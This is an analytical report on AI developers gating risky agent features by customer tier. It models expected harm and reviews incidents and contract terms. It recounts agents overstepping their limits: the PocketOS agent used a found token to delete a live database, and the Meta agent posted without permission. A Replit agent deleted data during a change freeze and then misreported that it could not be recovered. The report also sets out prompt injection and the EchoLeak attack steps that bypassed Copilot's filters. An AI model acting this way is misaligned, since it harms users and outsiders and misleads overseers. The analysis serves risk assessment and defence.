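# Releasing risky AI agent features to selected customers first: harm, evidence and who bears the risk

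## What customer-tier gating is and how agent features have been released under it

Customer-tier gating is the practice of opening a feature of an AI product to some classes of customer before others. Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer plans ranging from free accounts through personal subscriptions to contracts with large organisations, and they seldom release a new function on every plan the same day. Much of what they hold back is harmless, like a new voice or a faster model. Safety becomes a concern when the function is an *agent feature*, which lets an AI model take actions with outside effects, such as running commands, filling in forms or making purchases.

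One example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 and has since replaced with ChatGPT Work. It worked on its own virtual computer, with a web browser, a command line and links to the user's other accounts, such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have only listed what to buy.

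### Mistaken answers and mistaken actions

A mistaken answer does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, so a person has a chance to notice the error first. When an agent mistakenly sends a payment or an email, people notice the error only afterwards, and fixing it may depend on the goodwill of a shop or a stranger. The loss may also fall on an *outsider*, a person or firm that an agent's action can harm but that has no contract with the developer or its customer about the agent.

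OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, gives everyday examples of what could go wrong. The agent might buy the wrong product, or enter personal details in an online form that the user never meant to share. OpenAI's main remedy was to train the agent to stop for the user's approval before completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent stopped in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in all of the financial transactions. OpenAI thought the 91% figure was too low because of flaws in the test.

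Other people can also cause an agent's mistakes deliberately through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. An attacker might put invisible text on a web page instructing any visiting agent to send over the contents of its user's mailbox. OpenAI measured how well the model resisted such attacks without the monitors and filters included in the finished product. In the visual browser, it ignored planted instructions in 95% of cases. When an attack required the agent to retrieve sensitive information before sending it, the model resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, the company's earlier and less capable browsing agent.

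At launch, OpenAI warned that the agent's "expanded tools and broader user reach" raised its overall risk. The case for gating starts with reach. If having more users adds to the risk, a developer can reduce it by temporarily limiting the agent to fewer people.

### Price, contract and identity

A *customer tier* is a class of customers set by price, business contract or verified identity. A *gate* is a rule that makes a feature available to some tiers but not others, usually temporarily. The feature is in *preview* while only the selected tiers can use it. A successful preview ends in *general availability*, when the developer declares the feature a finished product. A generally available feature may still be limited to paying customers.

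Gating by price admits anyone who pays. In late 2026, ChatGPT's personal subscriptions above the cheaper plans were Plus, at $20 a month, and three versions of Pro, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list at $100, $200 and $500. OpenAI has more than once limited an agent to the more expensive plans. Operator was available only to Pro subscribers. Among personal plans, Pro was also at first the only one to include "dots", the assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026 to work on a user's errands between conversations. A Pro subscription is evidence that a customer has money and wants the product, but not that they are careful or skilled.

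Under a gate by business contract, the developer releases a feature to organisations. An *enterprise customer* is an organisation that buys under such a contract and manages its staff's access through administrators, who can withhold features from employees even after the developer has released them to the firm. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these controls for agents that a whole team builds and shares. On the larger plans, administrators choose who may build or use an agent, restrict the tools and actions available to each group of staff, and can suspend an agent. But business customers range from banks with compliance departments to small firms on ChatGPT's Team plan, which cost $30 a month in 2025 according to VentureBeat.

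Identity gates admit only people or organisations that have verified who they are. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting American online retailers and service firms create an agent to answer their customers' questions, provided they first passed an identity check run by Persona (*Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of OpenAI's release notes, 2026). Identity gates need not depend on price. University laboratories can apply for free ChatGPT seats, but they need separate approval to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, as OpenAI announced in October. Knowing who a customer is lets the developer trace misuse to them and refuse them access later.

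Developers also restrict new features in ways unrelated to customer tier. In a *percentage rollout*, they switch a feature on for a random share of users and raise the share as they gain confidence. Because the early users are chosen at random, they resemble the rest, whereas people who pay $200 a month may not. Developers also limit features by age and country, often to comply with the law. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots came late to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland because regulatory approval took extra time. Developers can combine these restrictions with a customer-tier gate. When OpenAI gradually released Wallet, a function that lets dots pay for things, it required users to have a Pro subscription, which is a customer-tier gate, but also to be 18 or over, be in the United States and have an American card.

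The idea of graduated access predates AI agents. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit two earlier writers on the release of AI models. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed systems, through staged release and hosted access, to models that anyone may download, with a trade-off between control and openness at each point. Toby Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which the developer provides a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. Both were writing about how a developer releases a model. Toh and Jain treat who may use it as a separate question, which they would have independent bodies decide. Under their scheme, a system that works for long periods with delegated authority to take outside actions would move towards access for vetted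 organisations only. Dots seem to fit that description, and since December 2026 they have been available to anyone in the countries OpenAI serves for $20 a month.

### Who got access first

OpenAI's public notes date each step of a release, so its products are the easiest to compare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the date that product reached large organisations. The newest entry in the table comes from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI (2026) announced Presence, a service that sets up agents to deal with a company's own customers or staff. In the table, "Edu" means the plan for universities and other educational institutions.

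| Agent feature | Opened | First customers | Later customers | Company record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Pro the same day, Plus and Team in the days after | Enterprise and Edu, 8 August 2025 | OpenAI launch post; OpenAI release notes |
| Workspace agents | 22 April 2026 | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers, in preview | General availability on Business, Enterprise and Edu | OpenAI launch post |
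| ChatGPT Work (web and mobile) | 9 July 2026 | Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu | Plus and Business, due within days | OpenAI release notes |
| Presence | 22 July 2026 | Eligible enterprises | No self-service version at launch | OpenAI launch post |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | Pro and Business Premium; Enterprise as a beta, off by default | Plus and Business Standard, 2 December 2026 | OpenAI release notes; OpenAI announcement |

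Only workspace agents and Presence went to organisations alone, and both make little sense for a private person. Businesses got at least one other feature first: ChatGPT Sites, which lets a user have the model build and host a website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the changelog for that plan, lists it in preview for Business workspaces on 2 June 2026 and in beta for Pro subscribers on 9 July. Enterprise-first release does happen, but it is not how agents are generally released.

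OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in the opposite order, with private subscribers getting it on the first day and large organisations waiting 22 days. It followed the same order in August 2026, when it let ChatGPT Work's browser continue on websites where the user had signed in, so that it could book an appointment at a motor vehicle office or fill in a passport renewal. OpenAI offered this to Plus and Pro subscribers and listed no business plan. An agent inside a signed-in account can do more damage than one reading public pages. If gating by contract were mainly a way to send riskier functions to more closely supervised customers, one would expect business customers to get these features first.

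Price explains the order in the table better. On the web and phones, Work launched first for the most expensive personal plans and for Enterprise and Edu, while Plus subscribers and ordinary Business customers had to wait. Dots reached Business Premium customers in September and Business Standard customers in December. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, noticed that Work was immediately available in the desktop app on every plan, including free accounts, so customers who had to wait for it on the web and phones could already use the agent.

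Enterprise customers often get access to a feature that is off by default. OpenAI gave Enterprise and Edu workspaces a two-week preview of Work, during which the feature stayed off unless an administrator turned it on. After the preview, it would turn on automatically unless the administrator had opted out. Dots were also off by default at first. OpenAI announced in December that they were enabled by default on Enterprise, but Ortiz reported the same day that this change would come on 13 January, after a free trial. Once the default changes, a feature stays off only if an administrator acts to keep it off.

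Presence shows that an agent released only to selected customers can still reach people outside that group. Its customers are large firms that OpenAI has accepted, and OpenAI's engineers or selected partners lead each installation, but the agents talk to the firms' own callers. Those callers have not been through any selection and may not know that OpenAI selects the firms. The bank BBVA was exploring voice support for everyday banking in Mexico. On OpenAI's own telephone support line, the agent resolved 75% of inbound issues without a human, according to OpenAI.

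The time between limited and wider release also varies. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, to a limited set of organisations and planned a wider release over the following days. Dots reached Plus subscribers 64 days after Pro subscribers, and OpenAI tested them with selected Plus subscribers in November, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). The table lists only OpenAI releases, but Anthropic also first offered its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to some of its paying subscribers.

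### Safety, learning and the cost of computing

Developers say they release agents in stages for two reasons. The first is to limit harm while the safeguards are unproven. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* reported that OpenAI would widen access to Operator once it was confident of the agent's safety and usability at scale. The second is to learn before wider release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that limiting dots to Pro subscribers at first would help the company and its users find out how people use them. OpenAI also promised that general lessons from each Presence deployment would inform its research and improve the product for all customers.

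These purposes partly conflict. A developer that wants to limit harm should choose a few careful customers, but to learn what will go wrong in general use, it needs enough customers, including some careless ones, to run into the rare failures.

Computing costs would lead to much the same order of release. Agents work for long stretches and use a great deal of computing, which Altman also gave Ortiz as a reason for the Pro-only launch. In 2025, OpenAI delayed ChatGPT agent for Plus and Team users because of "higher-than-expected demand", and apologised when it finished that part of the rollout on 24 July, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX's rival agent had 800,000 paid weekly users by November 2026, and that Elon Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" against revenue. When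 OpenAI introduced new price tiers alongside dots, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, took them as a sign of how scarce computing had become.

Companies have a commercial motive to give premium subscribers features first even when capacity is plentiful, because early access is part of what a $100 subscription buys. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, observed that OpenAI often launches features, not only agents, on its higher plans first. Enterprises instead get a free trial of dots, which Ortiz read as an attempt to get them hooked.

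Caution and commercial interest can both lead a developer to release a feature to high-paying customers first, so the order of release doesn't show which motive is at work. The timing of wider release is more informative, because a developer limiting access for safety should expand it when there is evidence that the feature is safer, while one saving computing should expand it when the feature gets cheaper to run. OpenAI gave reporters both kinds of explanation for dots. It described Pro subscribers as eager early adopters who had helped make the product more reliable, which is partly a matter of safety. But the condition OpenAI had named in advance was about cost. A month earlier, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had told *Fortune* that reaching the mass of users would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI had one by December, when Forlini reported that it had begun sending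 some tasks to less costly models, one of which did the harder everyday jobs for about a seventh of the previous cost.

Restricting an agent feature to certain customers to save computing also limits the number of agents in use, but the restriction is lifted when computing capacity allows, whether or not the feature has proved safe. Pro subscribers in the United States began to get OpenAI's Wallet, which lets agents pay for things, on 13 November 2026, and Plus subscribers there followed on 2 December. OpenAI requires the user to approve each purchase by fingerprint or face, which should stop many mistakes. But the 19 days between the two releases were less than a billing month, so some of the first buyers would not yet have had a card statement that could reveal the remaining mistakes.

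## How restricting access changes expected harm

The damage an agent feature does depends on how many people use it, what they use it for, how many of its mistakes they catch and how serious the missed ones are. Excluding 95% of users could therefore prevent nearly all of the damage or hardly any.

### The harm formula

The formula counts *consequential actions*, meaning those that can cause a loss when they go wrong, such as paying a bill, deleting a file or emailing a client. If a tier has N users, and the agent takes a such actions a month for each of them, it takes N × a actions in all. Each has a probability p of failing, whether through the model's own error or a prompt injection, so the expected number of failures is N × a × p. People or software catch a share c of these before they do damage, which leaves a share of 1 − c. If each uncaught failure costs s dollars on average, then:

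expected harm per month = N × a × p × (1 − c) × s

The loss s is the sum of the customer's, the outsiders' and the developer's losses. When an agent orders the wrong part for a factory, the customer pays for the return. When it emails a client list to a stranger, the clients suffer. The developer may have to give refunds or lose business. The law can shift some of these losses afterwards, but the formula assigns each loss to the party that first bears it.

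It also assumes that doubling the users doubles the harm, but attackers' behavior could make this false. Attackers gain more from hiding instructions on web pages when more agents visit those pages, so p may rise with N. Restricting access would then reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of users. However, a company's agent is a more attractive target than a private person's because it can reach more valuable data. The example below ignores both effects and uses the same p for both tiers.

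### A worked example

This table gives illustrative numbers for a feature that a developer could release to the public, to enterprise customers or to both.

| | Public | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Consequential actions per user per month (a) | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of failure per action (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected failures per month | 200 | 100 |
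| Share caught in time (c) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Uncaught failures per month | 160 | 40 |
| Average loss per uncaught failure (s) | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $32,000 | $800,000 |

If the developer releases the feature to everyone at once, the expected harm in the first month is $832,000. Releasing it to enterprise customers first excludes 95% of users and prevents 80% of uncaught failures, but it prevents only about 4% of the harm. Each enterprise user uses the agent ten times as much as an excluded user. Enterprise users also catch three times the share of failures, but each failure they miss costs a hundred times as much.

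The result depends heavily on that last figure, the loss from an uncaught enterprise failure. If that loss is s dollars and the other numbers stay fixed, the gate removes a share of first-month harm equal to 800 / (800 + s). If an uncaught failure at a company costs $200, the same as one at home, the gate removes 80% of the harm. At $800, the two groups contribute equally and the gate removes half. If the enterprise loss stays at $20,000, companies would have to catch 98.4% of failures instead of 60% to bring their harm down to the public's $32,000.

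A developer can reduce expected harm much further by admitting fewer enterprise customers. In this example, having 5,000 company users instead of 50,000 lowers the first month's expected harm to $80,000, about 90% less than under a full release. Most of that reduction comes from keeping out other companies rather than the public.

An average loss of $20,000 per uncaught failure can also come from very unequal losses. If 999 in every 1,000 uncaught failures cost nothing and the other costs $20 million, the average is still $20,000. But an enterprise preview with 40 uncaught failures a month would have only about a 4% chance of a $20 million failure in any given month. Its developer could easily finish the preview believing that failures cost little.

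### Delaying, reducing and moving harm

Keeping the public out for a month avoids $32,000 of expected harm in that month, though it may avoid less if some of the excluded people use another company's agent in the meantime. The public also goes without the feature in that month, and if the feature doesn't change, their first month of use will be just as dangerous when it comes. This is a *delay* in harm, as opposed to a *reduction*, which means that a month of use does less harm than it would have without the preview.

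Restricting access can also shift harm onto different people. Suppose that 70% of enterprise losses fall on outsiders, such as a company's clients or the people in its records. They would then bear $560,000 of the $800,000 lost in the first month. Even if outsiders also bore all the losses from public use, keeping the public out would lower their total only from $592,000 to $560,000. Few of these outsiders would know about the preview.

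Whether releasing to enterprises first shifts these losses onto outsiders depends on what the developer would have done instead. If it would have released the feature to everyone on the same day, outsiders would have faced the $560,000 anyway, so restricting access shifted no losses onto them, though it did little to protect them. If it would have started with private subscribers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, choosing enterprises first raises first-month harm from $32,000 to $800,000, most of it borne by people who had no say. If it would have kept testing the feature internally, but launched early because an enterprise preview seemed safe, the whole $800,000 is additional harm.

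These comparisons leave out benefits. Companies may gain far more from an agent than private users do, which could justify a larger expected loss. But the gains would go mainly to the customer and the developer.

### What administrators can control

The main argument for starting with companies is that they have a higher c. Many have security staff and people who decide what software employees may use, and developers give companies controls that private users lack.

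OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe browser controls released on 3 September. Administrators can decide which websites the agent may use, restrict uploads and downloads, and set how long an employee's approval of a site lasts. They can also allow or block individual programs on the employee's computer. A short list of approved websites lowers p because the agent visits fewer pages where a stranger could have planted instructions. Banning uploads lowers s because an agent that has gone wrong has one less way to send files out.

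Administrators can also stop an agent from starting work without a person asking. In August, OpenAI introduced tasks that begin when an email arrives or a message appears in Slack, a workplace chat service. These tasks stay off until an administrator allows them, which is sensible because anyone could start one by emailing an employee.

The controls help only if administrators use them properly, and some are easy to misunderstand. An employee may have several roles in OpenAI's system. If an administrator turns a permission off for one role, the employee still has it if another of their roles grants it. A separate setting, Lockdown Mode, can restrict functions that use the network regardless of what the roles allow. The browser rules apply only on supported programs and devices.

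Some companies limit the damage by running agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that should keep them from reaching anything important. Others rely on records of what agents do. On GitHub, a service where companies store and review computer code, the audit log records which actions an agent took and for whom. Administrators can also view agent sessions across the company for the past 24 hours, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview*. A log can't prevent a deletion, so it does little to lower c, but it may lower s by helping staff find and repair the damage sooner.

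### How closely companies watch their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent evidence that companies use agents cautiously. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in use or in pilot. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams also said in interviews that they deployed agents internally first, because mistakes there did less harm and more people were available to supervise. If customers in a preview behave the same way, c will be higher and s lower during the preview than later on.

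There are reasons not to count on it. In the survey, 40% of the systems mainly served external customers, so many companies had already moved past internal use. The researchers collected their data between April and November 2025. Most of the agents followed a fixed workflow, which gives people natural points at which to check, and an agent that chooses its own steps offers fewer of these. The sample also leaves out projects that never reached a pilot.

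Supervision looks looser among individual employees. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 staff, and then surveyed 115. Only 30.8% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on their own projects. Most (73.9%) reviewed an agent's changes by hand, but 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. Checking afterwards works well for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late once an agent has sent an email or deleted a database.

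The interviews also suggest that one safeguard can weaken another. Three of the practitioners paid less attention to an agent's requests when it was working in a controlled environment, because they trusted the sandbox. That is reasonable if the sandbox works, but if it has a gap, there may be nobody watching when the agent gets through.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar readiness to save effort among 17 experienced users. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. These programmers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers expected less experienced people to have more trouble.

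Neither interview study counted how many failures people caught, so neither gives a value for c. Both are also about programmers, who probably understand agents better than the sales or personnel staff that companies now give them to. Values of 0.6 for companies and 0.2 for the public are plausible, but so is a much smaller gap.

Commercial surveys report worse results, though their sponsors profit when readers are alarmed. Deloitte, which sells advice on managing AI, reports that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for agent activity they had not authorised. AvePoint, which sells software for controlling such activity, paid for the research.

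### Agent failures inside companies

Wider permissions and shared data can turn a single mistake at a company into a loss for many people. For example, on 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm whose software handles bookings for car-rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a *staging environment*, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It used the token to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, and in nine seconds erased the live database stored there.

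Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that rental companies lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Neither the rental companies nor the drivers had agreed to anything about the agent, so both were outsiders. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry whose summary was written by AI, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

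PocketOS had kept the agent in a test environment and written safety rules into the project's configuration, but the token the agent used gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens had not made the narrower options obvious. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. PocketOS's controls did not stop the deletion, but Railway eventually restored the data from disaster backups that it kept elsewhere.

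Recovery also limited the damage when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the product and had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand. Lemkin lost time and confidence in the product, but the people in the database seem to have suffered no lasting harm. He was a single founder running an experiment, without the administrators and security staff of a large enterprise.

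Not every company has a working backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped months of finished work. According to the report, the backups also failed and the season could not air.

Large technology companies have had failures as well. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. The agent itself only posted text, but an employee who followed its mistaken advice exposed company and user data to staff who should not have had access, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The people whose data became visible were outsiders, but the exposure lasted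 only about two hours, and Meta told Knowles (2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*) that the data did not leave the company.

In December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for a reported 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). The *Financial Times* linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, but Amazon attributes it to a person's error in setting access controls. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The interruption affected only a service that helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. Even on Amazon's account, an agent working under an employee's role can do whatever that role allows, which at a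 cloud company may include disrupting a service that other businesses use.

In each of these cases the trouble started inside the company. With EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a stranger could have started it with a single email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack worked:

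1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and it retrieves the email along with confidential files.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot adds an image to its answer, with the confidential information written into the image's web address.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically and so sends the information to the attacker.

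Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, another that removed outside links, and a rule against loading images from unknown sites. The attack got past all three, avoiding the image rule by sending the request through Microsoft's own Teams service. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image, so even a careful employee had little chance of catching the attack.

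Nobody is known to have lost data. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and customers did not have to do anything. EchoLeak still shows why a failure at an enterprise could do much more harm than one affecting a private user, because Copilot could read everything the employee could read, including other people's confidential work.

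These cases can't be used to estimate p, because nobody knows how many agent actions succeeded for each one that failed. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the same limitation, although it collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera also sells data security, which gives it an interest in publicizing such cases. The cases are more useful as evidence about s, since they show that a company's failures can affect outsiders and that the size of the loss often depends on whether somebody can undo the action.

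### When a delay becomes a reduction

A preview reduces harm, rather than just delaying it, only if the developer or somebody else learns something during the preview that makes later use safer, by lowering p or s or by raising c.

Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion is an example of such a lesson, although it did not come from a preview. Railway (2026) announced a week later that customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the programming interface. This doesn't make agents any less likely to delete the wrong volume, but it lowers s when they do. Replit's changes after its own incident affected other parts of the formula. It began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which lowered the chance that work on a test version would destroy real data, and it improved its tools for restoring earlier versions.

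Both companies changed the product, so their other customers benefited. Amazon instead responded to its interruption by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. That may raise c at Amazon, but it doesn't protect other companies that use Kiro. During a preview, a bank might likewise discover that its agent has too much access and restrict that access. This would make the bank safer, but private users wouldn't benefit unless the developer heard of the problem and changed the feature or its default settings.

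Suppose, using the illustrative numbers, that a month's enterprise preview leads to a repair that lowers p by 10% in both tiers. Expected harm after general release then falls by $83,200 a month, from $832,000 to $748,800. If the alternative was to release nothing that month and then launch with the flaw still in place, the preview has added $800,000 of expected harm, and the repair takes almost ten months to offset it. A repair that halves p offsets it in about two months.

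If the developer had released the feature to everyone at once, it might have found the same flaw just as quickly. The preview's advantage would then be that public use began after the repair instead of before it. In the example, if the repair lowered p by 10%, the expected harm from a month of public use would fall from $32,000 to $28,800. If the developer repaired nothing during the preview, the expected harm would stay at $32,000.

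## What contracts let the developer control and whom they make responsible

A preview that leads to no repairs can still reduce harm if its contract makes customers more careful. For example, requiring them to check an agent's payments may stop a mistaken one. The contract also determines whether the developer or the customer pays when something goes wrong, but a clause that moves a $20,000 loss from the developer to the customer does not reduce the loss.

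The customer's plan determines which contract applies, so two people using the same agent can have different rights and duties. Anthropic puts its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork under consumer terms for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and under commercial terms for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans.

### Limits on use and duties of care

Permitted-use rules limit the jobs a customer may give an agent. Anthropic added a section on agents to its usage policy in September 2025, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported. Google Cloud extended its list of banned uses to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The list includes high-risk activities, emergency calls and unapproved cryptocurrency mining.

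Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* are stricter. Customers may use an AI preview only for evaluation and testing, and may not show its output to third parties, unless Google permits it in writing. These restrictions protect outsiders if customers obey them, because an agent used only in tests won't email real clients. But Google lifts both restrictions on its main agent platform for a long list of models, for paid previews, and for Co-Scientist, a system of agents that proposes scientific research.

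OpenAI sets similar limits in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted customers models with fewer restrictions for security work. Only a customer's approved internal staff may use these models, and only on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. Customers may not build this access into products for their clients. OpenAI could hardly impose that rule on Presence, because its agents are meant to talk to a firm's callers.

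Developers can detect some breaches of contract automatically. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company runs real-time classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests, on all traffic to its most capable models, even when a business reaches them through another company's cloud. Classifiers work well for spotting a request to break into a computer, but they would be less useful for enforcing a ban on commercial use, because a request from a live ordering system can look exactly like one from a test.

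Security duties mostly concern the customer's account with the developer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business is responsible for all activity under its account and must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has broken in. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement imposed a similar duty and forbade the customer's staff to share logins or bypass safety measures. These clauses may prevent account theft, but the developer often depends on the customer to notice and report it. They do little to limit the permissions an agent has elsewhere. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database belonged to an account at another company, and leaving such a token in a file would probably not breach either clause.

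Contracts that require human review could raise the share of failures that people catch. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who uses dots or a similar agent feature must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. Anthropic's business customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose, and whether a person should review it, "before using or sharing" it. They can do this with a draft report, but not when an agent emails a client before anyone has checked the message. Google sets a more specific duty for Co-Scientist, requiring customers to actively review, verify and meaningfully modify its proposals before using them.

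It's hard to tell when a customer has broken a duty to provide "appropriate" oversight. Many of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed let agents run with little active monitoring, which might be reasonable for a throwaway script but reckless for a payroll system. The developer would usually learn of inadequate oversight only after a failure, if at all.

### Reporting, feedback and suspension

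Anthropic's business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Such requests could expose a customer who is hiding something, but Anthropic has to become suspicious first. Google Cloud can ask customers for a written report on their use of installed software, but only to check that they have stayed within their licence limits. The audit clause in OpenAI's agreement let customers request an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's own security once a year.

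None of these clauses requires a customer to report an agent's mistakes to the developer. When an agent makes a mistaken payment, OpenAI requires the user to raise it promptly with the bank or payment provider. The bank may be able to recover the money, but it can't fix the agent, and OpenAI may never learn of the error.

Feedback clauses let the developer use whatever customers choose to tell it. OpenAI's agreement allowed this without restriction or payment, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Giving feedback is voluntary, so customers can keep quiet about a failure without breaching the clause, and they have reason to if the failure is embarrassing. OpenAI's agreement also barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, which may discourage customers from warning one another.

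Suspension is the developer's quickest sanction, because the developer controls the servers and doesn't need a court order. Anthropic may suspend a business if it reasonably believes the business is breaking the law or the usage policy, or if it sees a risk to its own services. Those grounds may not cover a customer whose agent keeps emailing strangers by mistake without breaking any rule. Anthropic could still end that customer's contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's agreement allowed it to ask the customer to suspend an offending employee, and to act itself if the customer did not do so promptly.

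Google Cloud gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach before suspending them, although ConductAtlas reports that since September 2026 Google can suspend them immediately in some cases. Suspension can prevent an agent from repeating a failure, but it will rarely come in time to prevent the first one, since an agent can do serious damage as quickly as the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

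### Warranties, indemnities and liability caps

A *warranty* is a promise about how a product will perform. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, which gave it a reason to describe an agent's safeguards accurately. If an agent failed to ask for approval as documented, the customer would have to notice and complain. Anthropic makes no comparable promise to businesses and supplies its services "as is".

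An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to a contract to cover the other's losses from specified claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to cover business customers against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a model reproduced copyrighted text. Neither promise covers losses from an agent deleting a database or paying the wrong person.

OpenAI's indemnity for model output may still make customers more careful, because it does not apply if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. OpenAI has a reason to check whether they did once a claim arrives. However, the indemnity also excludes output that a customer has combined with other companies' products, and agents often work inside such products.

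In return, an Anthropic business customer must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to data the customer supplied or to use that broke Anthropic's rules. So if an agent sends a company's client list to a stranger and the clients sue Anthropic, the company may have to pay for Anthropic's defence.

A *liability cap* is the most that one party can owe the other. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's current terms, it equals the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Google Cloud's cap is also tied to 12 months' fees. Anthropic also excludes whole kinds of loss, including lost profits and lost data. A company that pays Anthropic $50,000 a year might therefore recover very little if a deletion causes a $20,000 loss, even though that loss is below the cap. OpenAI's cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A cap doesn't require customers to do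 anything, but a customer that knows it can't recover its losses has more reason to keep backups.

There is a good argument for leaving most of the loss with the customer, because the customer decides what the agent can reach and whether to keep a backup. That argument is weaker when only the developer could have prevented the failure, as with EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. If a developer doesn't pay for such failures, it has less reason to spend money preventing them, though the fear of losing customers still gives it some.

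### What private users agree to

Private users of Claude take on more responsibility than businesses in one respect. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), they are responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software and interacting with other systems. They must also indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from any use of the service, whether or not they broke a rule. Anthropic does not protect them from intellectual-property claims in return. They may not rely on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time without notice.

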